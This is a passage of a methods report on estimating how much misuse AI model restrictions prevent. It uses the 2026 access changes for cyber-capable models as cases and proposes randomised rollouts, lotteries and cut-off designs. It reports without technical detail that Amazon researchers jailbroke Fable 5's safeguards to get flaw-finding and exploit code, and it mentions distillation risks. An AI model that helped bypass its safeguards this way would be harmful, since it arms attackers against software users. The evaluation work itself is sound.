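A permutation test compares the estimated effect in the restricted unit with the "effects" estimated for unrestricted units. Suppose that one country in ten blocks a model and the estimated effect is −8. The analyst repeats the calculation for each of the other nine as if it had imposed the block. If all nine estimates are closer to zero than −8, the real estimate ranks first out of ten, and the p-value is 1/10 = 0.10. It would still be 0.10 if the estimate were −800. With one restricted unit among N, the p-value can never be below 1/N, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 20 units. In the deepfake study by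 Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 4chan's board for adult requests ranked first of only ten sections, so the p-value could not be below 0.10.

The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as more units are restricted. There are 120 ways to choose three countries from ten, so the p-value can be as low as 0.008. But the shuffling should imitate how the developer chose. Among the 16 regions, the developer favoured high-crime ones, so a fair test should include only choices of six high-crime and two low-crime regions. There are 28 × 28 = 784 of those, compared with 12,870 ways to choose any eight.

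Even then, the test assumes that regions with the same crime level were equally likely to be restricted. Confounding by indication violates this assumption. If the developer picked a country because its fraud was about to surge, that country may well rank first of ten, but the ranking would show only that the country was unusual.

One other method uses a large number of unrestricted units to estimate how much restricted units vary by chance, assuming that both vary alike. Another uses many time periods instead of many units, and needs parallel trends to hold throughout. For a single unit with a synthetic control, *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) lets the unit's growth differ from the control's by a stated amount each period, and widens the interval to cover the worst case.

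### When incidents are rare

A study with plenty of units can still have too few incidents. Suppose that researchers record 20 serious incidents in the comparison group before a restriction, 20 there afterwards, 20 in the restricted group before and 16 afterwards. On a proportional scale, the estimate is

(16 / 20) / (20 / 20) = 0.8

or a fall of 20%. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm depends only on the four counts:

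√(1/20 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/16) ≈ 0.46

The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.3 to 2.0, so the restriction may have prevented about two-thirds of the incidents, doubled them, or had any effect in between.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs a standard error no larger than the logarithm of the ratio, divided by 2.8. This limit determines how many incidents each of the other three cells must contain.

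| True fall in incidents | Incidents needed per cell |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,900 |
| 20% | about 670 |
| 50% | about 80 |

Real incidents are rarely independent. If every fraud campaign produces ten reports, detecting a 20% fall takes about 6,700 reports per cell, because the chance variation is in the number of campaigns. A few very active users, like those who abused Grok, also raise the number of reports needed, and so do uneven weights.

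### Catastrophic misuse and its substitutes

The misuse that worries developers most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, may have an expected count close to zero. If there would be one such attack a century without a restriction, and the restriction halves the rate, the chance of seeing no attack in ten years is about 95% with the restriction and 90% without it. A decade without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the restriction works, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. No choice of estimator can change this, and comparing zero attacks before the restriction with zero after it would not show whether the restriction was worth having.

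Instead of counting catastrophes, evaluators can count a more common step towards them, such as blocked requests for help with a pathogen. This would at least show whether people are trying to get such help. But a developer that tightens its filter will block more requests even if nobody's behaviour changes, and its logs don't cover the users it has cut off.

A deeper problem is that some attempts are far more dangerous than others. In this invented example, almost all attempts come from people who could never succeed.

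| | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious amateurs | 990 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| Capable groups | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0010 |

A restriction that stops nine in ten amateurs and no capable groups cuts attempts by 89% but expected attacks by 8%. One that stops half the capable groups and no amateurs cuts attempts by 0.5% but expected attacks by about 45%. A study that counted attempts would make the first restriction look far more effective and would have almost no chance of detecting the second one's effect.

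Near misses are more informative when they come closer to real harm and when someone other than the developer records them. Orders for dangerous genetic sequences that DNA-synthesis companies refuse would be a better outcome measure than blocked prompts, because a buyer can place such an order whichever model gave the advice. Refused orders are also much rarer than blocked prompts, so low statistical power (see the power table) soon becomes a problem again. To convert a fall in refused orders into a number of attacks prevented, researchers would still have to judge how many of those buyers could have carried out an attack.

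## Applying the design to the restricted models of 2026

Hacking leaves more of a record than biological attacks do. Software companies publish dated notices when they fix a flaw, and security firms log many of the flaws that attackers use. Developers and the US government restricted several models in 2026 mainly because of their hacking skills, so the design is more likely to work for these models than for models restricted over rarer kinds of misuse.

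### Who had access, and when

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who got or lost access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations get Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure get it |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more organisations become eligible |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with stronger and weaker safeguards | The public gets Fable 5, and a few Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
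| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both after a US export-control order | Everyone loses access |
| 22 June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified defenders get it |
| 26 June | The US government allows a limited return of Mythos 5, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved US organisations get Mythos 5, and about 20 partners get Sol |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new filter | The public regains access |
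| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally | The public gets it |
| 21 August | Anthropic adds Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product | Business customers can run scans with it |
| 6 October | Anthropic divides its vetted access into three tiers | Approved security professionals get Mythos models |

An analyst could not use these dates as they stand, partly because access comes in degrees. OpenAI had already opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams in April, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much the levels differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) for a published flaw. The version for vetted users writes one, and GPT-5.5-Cyber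 also runs it against a live target.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order behind the June withdrawal covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, when it was already 13 June in Europe. Anthropic left its other models running. These would include Mythos Preview, so most Glasswing partners probably kept the model they had been using since April.

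GPT-5.6 may have changed between its preview and its release. The US government approved each preview partner individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The Commerce Department had its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run more tests before approving the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

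### The dispute over the June withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter stated the government's worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

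The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source says that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down without giving details of the threat.

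Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026). They wrote that other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

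Anyone with the Amazon report could check whether Fable 5 offered attackers anything that other models did not. Anthropic ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight produced the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported exploit did not require Fable 5. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because someone else might have used it to get help from Fable 5 that weaker models could not give. A better test would apply the jailbreak to tasks that weaker models fail and count how often Fable 5 succeeds.

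CAISI is well placed to run such a test. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the government was worried about something other than the safeguards. Some House members had already asked Commerce how it evaluates models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

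Attack statistics would be poor evidence of diversion to foreign intelligence services, because those services hide their operations. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also raises the possibility that China could copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The harm would then appear months later, in attacks that used a different model. Anthropic's logs are a better source of evidence, because they might contain records of accounts disguising their location or sending the large, systematic batches of questions that distillation requires. If the withdrawal stopped such accounts, it served its purpose, even if the number of recorded attacks did not change.

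Stamos and his fellow signatories also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Their letter partly undercuts this, because if other models can do the same security work, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can. The letter also says that Fable 5's filters were so strict that they became a joke among security experts on launch day, so defenders were getting little security help from it. They may have lost more in ordinary programming, where a stronger model could write safer code. The partners who lost Mythos 5 had more to lose. Records of how quickly they fixed flaws before, during and after the withdrawal would show whether it slowed them down.

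### Three possible comparisons

Neither the developers' announcements nor Kessler's testimony estimates how many attacks any of these restrictions prevented. Mosk's comparison of Glasswing firms with Chinese ones comes closest to a causal study, but it measures how many flaws firms disclose rather than how many attackers exploit. To go further, an analyst could try three comparisons.

| | (a) The June withdrawal | (b) Partners' software | (c) Vetted access |
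|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Day | Software product | Organisation |
| Comparison | Days when the public had Fable 5 | Similar products whose makers had no early access | Applicants still waiting for approval |
| Weights | None possible, since everyone lost access at once | Size, age, programming language, past flaws | Sector, size, past incidents, tier requested |
| Outcome | Attacks, dated from when they began | Flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed | Time taken to fix flaws, and break-ins |
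| Concurrent changes | Rival models, Microsoft's monthly fixes | OpenAI's security tools, Anthropic's scans of open-source code | Login rules that applicants must adopt, new models |
| Likely bias | Makes the withdrawal look useless or harmful | Makes early access look less useful than it was | Makes access look more useful than it was |

Only the comparison in (a) directly estimates how much misuse a restriction prevents. The comparison in (b) tests the argument for giving defenders a head start, and (c) shows what happens when a developer lifts a restriction for people it trusts.

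### (a) Before, during and after 12 June

The public had Fable 5 for about three days, lost it for 18 and then got it back. If the model was helping attackers, attacks should have risen, fallen and risen again. A change that reverses twice on known dates is normally persuasive evidence that the model was the cause, because few other causes would follow the same pattern.

Three days is too short for that pattern to show. Suppose criminals used Fable 5 to start 10 attacks a day from 9 to 11 June, and victims noticed each attack 10 days later. The 30 attacks would enter the records from 19 to 21 June, in the middle of the withdrawal. An analyst who compared recorded attacks would conclude that the withdrawal had caused them. Dating each attack from its start would fix this, but victims often don't know when an attack started.

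Nobody kept access either, so there was no comparison group at first. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans could have kept the models, and their accounts would have provided one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. These organisations form a small comparison group, because on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. An analyst with the list could compare the two groups, but the comparison would measure only the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and would cover only days or weeks.

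Attackers also had good substitutes. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos ten times each on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Mythos three times, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result concerns capability, and an attacker would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, but they would have had to get past Fable 5's safeguards too.

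Fable 5's own filter makes the expected effect smaller still. When the filter blocked a request, an older Opus model answered instead, and the Opus models stayed on sale during the withdrawal. A hacker whose request was blocked before the withdrawal, on 11 June, got an answer from Opus and could still have got one on 15 June. The withdrawal could therefore prevent only misuse that had been getting past the filter.

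Other things changed during the same weeks. Microsoft issues its monthly security fixes on the second Tuesday, which was 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. Attackers study such fixes to find the flaws in older versions, so exploitation might have risen that week even without the release. OpenAI's releases of 22 and 26 June came during the withdrawal.

The return of Fable 5 is no better as a comparison, because the product was different. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their normal limits only until 7 July, after which they had to pay for credits, so use may have fallen because of the price. Fable 5 had also been back for only eight days when GPT-5.6 was released to the general public on 9 July.

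Anthropic could use its logs for a narrower study. Some accounts used Fable 5 heavily in those three days and others never tried it, while both groups had the Opus models throughout. Anthropic would weight the accounts to adjust for earlier use, then compare how each group's hacking requests to Opus changed from before 9 June to after 12 June. A larger rise among the Fable 5 users would suggest that they had moved their requests to the older models. The study would miss anyone who switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, and it would measure requests rather than attacks.

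### (b) Software inside and outside Project Glasswing

Glasswing offers better data because its two waves of partners were eight weeks apart and many figures are available. Anthropic says partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the first month. Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

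Those numbers are evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws, but someone has to fix the flaws before anyone is safer. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 by 22 May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of fixes "weird" and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

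One oddity is that Anthropic gives two weeks as the average time to fix a serious flaw. If it had reported flaws at a steady pace for T weeks, and maintainers fixed them at a constant rate with an average wait of τ weeks, the share still unfixed would be

(τ / T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

If fixes took two weeks on average (τ = 2), maintainers would have fixed about 370 of the 530 reported flaws in the 6.4 weeks from 7 April to 22 May, leaving 30% unfixed. They fixed only 75, which implies an average wait of about 20 weeks. Even if Anthropic had reported all 530 in the last two weeks, the average would be about six weeks. The two-week figure most likely covers only flaws that already have a fix, which are bound to be the ones fixed quickly.

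Anthropic offers other explanations for the low number. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and several had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. An analyst using time-to-fix as an outcome should therefore include unfixed flaws, counting each as having waited at least until the study ended. Otherwise, a group that fixes a few flaws quickly and ignores the rest would look better than one that works through them all.

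The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, or about 6%. It also says that those 97 were under 1% of all the flaws the project had discovered. The second percentage is misleading because the total includes flaws that partners found in their own products, but the 97 excludes the flaws that partners fixed, even though Mozilla alone had fixed 271.

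The best outcome measure for misuse is the number of software flaws that attackers exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of these flaws, which lists the vendor, the product and the date CISA added each one. The catalogue doesn't record how many victims the attackers had, and CISA may add a flaw long after the first attack.

As with Grok's images, the analyst should use the number of exploited flaws as well as the share. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited 1.8% of the Glasswing firms' flaws before the project. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release. If a firm disclosed 5,000 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers still exploited 18, the share would fall from 1.8% to 0.36% even though nobody was safer.

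It also matters whether attackers exploited a flaw before or after a fix existed, because combining the two counts could hide a real benefit. Early access should reduce the number of flaws exploited before a fix exists, because partners find those flaws first. It might increase the number exploited afterwards, since attackers can learn from every published fix where to look in computers that nobody has updated.

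#### Finding comparable software

A propensity score could include a product's size, age, programming language and past flaws, all measured before April. But Anthropic invited the makers of the most important software. Apple, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and Mozilla also had the model, so the makers of all the major browsers had access and there is no similar browser to compare them with. Overlap also fails for operating systems, for much the same reason. The analyst would have to drop browsers and operating systems and study smaller products, which Anthropic was less concerned to protect.

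The organisations that joined on 2 June are the most natural comparison group, because Anthropic eventually chose them too. But Anthropic deliberately picked them from industries the first group mostly lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. Organisations had also spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Those that lobbied hardest may also have been improving their security in other ways.

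The eight weeks between the waves are also too short. A flaw that a partner reported to another maintainer on 7 April might not become public until 6 July, 90 days later. By then, the comparison organisations could have had the model for a month. The gap varies between organisations because each new one first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the announcement doesn't list their access dates.

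Outsiders cannot even be sure who was in the first wave. At first, Anthropic named only the 12 launch partners, and some of the rest may have ended up in an analyst's comparison group. If a share c of that group secretly had access, and access works equally well for everyone, then

estimate = true effect × (1 − c)

With c = 0.3, a programme that prevented 10 exploited flaws would appear to have prevented 7.

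Many open-source projects benefited from Mythos Preview without being partners, because Anthropic scanned them. For example, in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, the model found a flaw that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The fix protects every product that installs it, whether or not the maker belongs to Glasswing. Weighting could worsen the bias from such shared code, because products of the same age and programming language are more likely to use the same libraries.

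The analyst can limit this problem by separating flaws in a firm's own code from flaws in the third-party libraries it uses. Comparing only the firms' own code would give a cleaner result, but it would leave out fixes to shared libraries, which may be the project's largest benefit because they reach the most people.

Firms outside Glasswing were meanwhile getting help from OpenAI. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that Codex Security had scanned over 30,000 codebases by late June, and that its users had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. OpenAI also began letting security companies build its vetted models into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). If these tools helped outsiders more than partners, they would make Glasswing look less effective. But some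 partners used them too. Cisco, a Glasswing launch partner, also worked with OpenAI's models.

On 21 August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and announced plans to build the model into other companies' security products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The comparison therefore ends by late summer, because an analyst could no longer assume that a firm outside Glasswing was not using Mythos 5.

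Most of these problems make early access look less useful than it was, so a clear benefit despite them would be fairly convincing. Selection is the main problem that could make it look more useful than it was, because partners had to have good security to get in and might have suffered fewer attacks anyway.

### (c) Vetted users admitted at different dates

The vetted-access programmes admit organisations continuously, which should give an analyst many cohorts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules the company has used since October. Under these rules, Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids.

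Approved organisations differ from the rest in obvious ways, so it makes more sense to compare them with applicants who are still waiting. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days, which leaves too little time for this comparison. Red Team applications are supposed to take two weeks but have been taking longer because of high demand. If two similar firms apply on different days and one waits an extra three weeks because the queue has grown, the delay has little to do with either firm's security, much like the accidental delay of Change.org's writing tool in Australia.

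Some delays depend on the firm applying. Anthropic tells applicants that independently verifiable evidence speeds up a review, so well-organised firms probably get access sooner, and they probably also fix flaws faster. The propensity score should therefore include the kind of evidence each firm submitted and how complete it was. An analyst could also use the length of the queue on the day a firm applied instead of the firm's actual wait.

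While a firm waits for Red Team Access, it gets the lower tier, Defense Access, if it qualifies. The comparison therefore measures the difference between the two tiers, which is smaller than the difference between Red Team Access and no access.

Admission also comes with new security rules. Red Team applicants need phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Suppose a firm suffers 10 break-ins a year, the new logins prevent 3 and the model helps to prevent 2. Comparing the firm with one that never applied would attribute all 5 prevented break-ins to the model. Comparing it with other Red Team applicants is better, because they must confirm that they have the same controls before Anthropic approves them.

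This problem will soon affect the lowest tier too, since Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins from 15 December 2026. OpenAI introduced a similar rule on 1 June for individuals who use its most permissive models. An analyst who pooled people admitted before and after such a date would be mixing two treatments.

Use often begins after the approval date. In a large company, an administrator must switch on access, and Mythos models take about five more business days to reach customers who use them through another company's cloud service. Counting from approval therefore measures the effect of being admitted, including any delay before staff start work. Red Team Access is also limited to 75 people per organisation, so even a large effect on their work might barely show in the break-in figures of a company with thousands of engineers.

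Anthropic and OpenAI have the admission dates, but outsiders have to rely on firms' own announcements. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports one such case from August. ArmorCode sells security software, and companies with something to sell are more likely to publicise their admission than hospitals or water utilities, so a sample built from announcements would consist mostly of security vendors.

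Even with the developers' data, the design would reveal little about misuse. Everyone it covers has passed a check, and Anthropic keeps records of what they do with the model, so few of them are likely to abuse it. Anthropic turns down most of the people whose misuse the vetting is meant to prevent, so an analyst cannot measure how access would affect them. Firms that fail at first and pass later are the most similar group that gets access, since Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If their rate of suspicious requests rose no more after admission than that of firms accepted the first time, it would suggest that Anthropic could relax its requirements slightly, but it would not show what the firms it never accepts would have done.

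## Planning a release so that its effect can be measured

A long queue at Anthropic can delay a firm's access for reasons unrelated to the firm's own security. A developer could create such delays on purpose by drawing lots to decide when each applicant it has already accepted gets access. Propensity-score weighting balances groups only on measured characteristics, but drawing lots also balances unmeasured ones on average, including the developer's private warnings and how hard each applicant lobbied.

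### Random order of admission

In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider this design particularly relevant when planners expect an intervention to do more good than harm, or cannot deliver it to everyone at once. Giving software defenders early access could meet both conditions.

In a hypothetical rollout, a developer accepts 40 organisations, about as many as Anthropic added to its launch partners in April. All 40 first adopt the required logins and staff checks, so that these changes don't coincide with getting access to the model. The developer then randomly assigns the organisations to four waves of ten and admits one wave every two months, after a two-month baseline. The table shows the average number of security incidents per organisation, in italics for organisations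 that have access.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 10 | *8* | *11* | *9* | *9* |
| Wave 2 | 10 | 10 | *12* | *9* | *9* |
| Wave 3 | 10 | 10 | 14 | *10* | *9* |
| Wave 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 12 | *10* |
| With access minus without | | −2 | −2.5 | −2.7 | |

Access prevents 2 incidents in an organisation's first period and 3 in each later one. In period 3, attackers get a new open model, which adds 4 incidents at every organisation. Wave 2 gains access in that period and its incidents rise from 10 to 12, so a before-and-after comparison would make access look harmful. Comparing organisations with and without access in the same period gives the right answer, because the open model affects both groups.

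Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, call comparisons between groups in the same period "vertical" and before-and-after comparisons "horizontal". Only vertical comparisons preserve the randomisation. Kennedy-Shaffer (2024), in *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator*, notes that randomising the rollout order also implies parallel trends, so the analyst no longer has to defend that assumption.

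Chance differences between waves remain. If incidents vary between organisations with a standard deviation of 5, the period 3 comparison of 20 organisations with 20 has a standard error of about 1.6, and the 95% interval runs from −5.6 to +0.6. The analyst can narrow it by using the baseline:

estimate = gap in period 3 − b × gap in period 1

Setting b to 0 ignores the baseline, and setting it to 1 gives difference-in-differences. If the order is random, the estimate is right on average for any fixed b, so the analyst can choose the most precise one. If the correlation between an organisation's incidents in the two periods is 0.8, the best b is 0.8, and the interval shrinks to between −4.4 and −0.6. If the correlation is only 0.3, difference-in-differences gives a standard error 18% larger than ignoring the baseline does. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna,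 2021) extends this idea to rollouts with many dates. In a randomised rollout of police training in Chicago, its standard errors were smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator by a factor of 1.4 to 8.4.

Once wave 4 enters in period 5, every organisation has access. The averages of 9 and 10 then show only that new entrants benefit less than organisations that have had the model for longer. If incidents later fell to 5 everywhere, the analyst could not tell whether the model had become more useful or attackers had lost interest. Hargreaves and colleagues therefore recommend basing the main analysis on periods when some units have the intervention and others do not. In this example, those periods include six months of access for wave 1 and less for the later waves. Delaying the last wave further would extend the comparison, if the developer could justify the wait.

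Spillover can occur even when the release order is random, for example when an organisation in wave 1 fixes a flaw in a library that waiting organisations also use. Putting organisations that share code in the same wave helps, but leaves fewer independent units. Waiting organisations may also change their behaviour because they know their start date. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends keeping start dates secret where possible, but notes that units may need time to prepare.

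Outside decisions can also disrupt long trials. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (Prost, Binik and colleagues, 2015) includes one team's report that it had returned the funding for a planned trial because the local health board had started a competing programme. If a rival AI tool reached all 40 organisations in period 3, the later comparisons would still be fair, but they would measure what the model adds to that tool. The analyst should report each period separately.

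A trial of this size is too small to measure effects on rare outcomes. If each organisation has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, the expected number of break-ins in period 3 among the 20 still waiting is 0.17. The developer could measure minor incidents or the time taken to fix flaws instead.

### A lottery for scarce places

If a developer has more acceptable applicants than places, it can choose among them by lottery and compare those who get access with those who don't. Applicants who lose the lottery may go without access for longer than the last group in a stepped-wedge trial, so the comparison can last longer.

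A lottery in Oregon shows why randomisation is worth the effort. In 2008 the state drew lots to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime* (Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, 2024) found no significant effect of coverage on criminal charges or convictions. Its confidence intervals ruled out most earlier estimates of a reduction in crime, which came from quasi-experimental studies, a category that includes difference-in-differences. Differences in the people and places studied may explain some of the gap, but hidden confounding in the earlier studies is an obvious possible cause.

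AI companies have run lotteries too. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms when Microsoft was limiting each firm to 300 licences for its Copilot assistant. Half the workers were assigned a licence by lot, and they spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others. Many of them seldom used Copilot, and some workers who lost the draw got a licence anyway, so the researchers estimated the effect of regular use by, in essence, dividing the effect of winning by the difference in regular use between the groups. The result was 3.6 fewer hours a week, which implies a difference in regular use of about 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6). Oregon's lottery had a similar gap. Its winners were only about 25 points more likely than the losers to have insurance over the following year, according to *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*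 (Finkelstein, 2012). A study of misuse could make the same correction if researchers knew who had gained access, but the developer's records would not show which losers used another company's model instead.

A lottery can measure the effect of access only for those who enter it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because entrants had only a 50% chance of a licence. A developer would probably admit the makers of browsers and operating systems without a draw, which would leave them out of the measurement.

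Programmes that admit people continuously can randomise the order in which they admit them. In *Local Housing Choice Voucher Distribution Policies Impact Healthcare Utilization*, a housing authority placed about 3,000 applicants on its waiting list in random order, and researchers compared those it had reached with those still waiting. Each week, Anthropic could likewise randomise the order of Red Team applications that have passed their checks.

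A lottery can also measure spillover if the developer randomises in two stages. The developer might first randomly assign each industry an admission rate of 20% or 80%, then admit that share of its applicants by lottery. Suppose firms that lost the draw average 10 incidents in the 20% industries and 7 in the 80% industries. The estimate would then be that the extra admissions prevented an average of 3 incidents at each firm without the model. It would be imprecise because there are few industries.

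### A published cut-off

A developer that will not leave admission to chance can still make its decisions easier to study. OpenAI judges applicants for Daybreak, its programme of cybersecurity access, on factors such as identity checks, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen security more widely. Suppose a developer turned such judgements into a score out of 100 and admitted everyone with 70 or more. An applicant with 69 is probably much like one with 71, so a jump in outcomes at 70 is likely to be an effect of access. This method is called regression discontinuity. The analyst fits a line on each side of the cut-off:

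incidents = a + b × D + c × (S − 70) + d × D × (S − 70)

where S is the score, D is 1 for admitted applicants and b is the jump. In an invented example, rejected applicants average 15 incidents and admitted ones 6, a difference of −9. But the lines reach 12 and 9 at the cut-off, so the effect of access there is −3. The other 6 incidents come from differences between high and low scorers.

Near the cut-off, the method removes confounding by both measured and unmeasured factors, provided that applicants cannot control their scores precisely. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, suggest checking whether scores bunch at the cut-off, which could mean that people have manipulated them. They also note that including scores further from the cut-off adds data but makes the result depend more on whether the fitted lines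 have the right shape.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used the method on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Around the higher threshold, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking by the person who wrote it and, in threads of up to 20 comments, by other people. Hiding comments had no significant effect. An AI developer whose filter scores requests could run this analysis on its existing logs.

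The result applies only at the threshold, so it doesn't cover Facebook's worst comments, which score far above it, or a developer's most worrying applicants, who score far below 70. Spillover is also still a problem, since firms with similar scores may well run the same software. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* suggests the method for very rare diseases if routine surveillance records the cases. The equivalent here would be a national register of break-ins that covered both rejected and admitted applicants, though few of those applicants would score close to 70.

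### Varying the strictness of safeguards

Tests of safeguards can use far larger samples, because a developer can randomise accounts instead of organisations. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the developer randomly assigns each account a limit of either 0.5 or 0.6, above which its requests are blocked. Only requests scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 are treated differently across accounts, and these should be requests the developer would be willing to answer for everybody.

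A change of filter is a good opportunity to measure the filter's effect on misuse. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, it could have switched accounts to the new filter in random order over a few weeks. Accounts still on the old filter would have been the comparison group, and no account would have got a looser filter than the one Anthropic had already judged acceptable.

This removes confounding by differences between users, and rival releases affect both groups alike. The developer could see whether blocked users reword the request, try something more dangerous or stop, but not what they do with other models. People can also share successful prompts or open second accounts. The developer would learn little about requests far above 0.6, where the rare but catastrophic misuse would be.

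### Refusals that happen by chance

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way to study refusals without running an experiment. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appeared in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once.

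Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, covering 15 models, and kept prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. The propensity score was the probability of a refusal, given a numerical summary of the prompt's content and its risk rating. Kireyev used a doubly robust estimator to compare conversations in which the model refused with similar ones in which it answered. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

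Of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, seven showed a significant fall, of between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for the prompt made a large difference in some cases. Before adjustment, users refused by Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue. After adjustment, the gap shrank to 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply.

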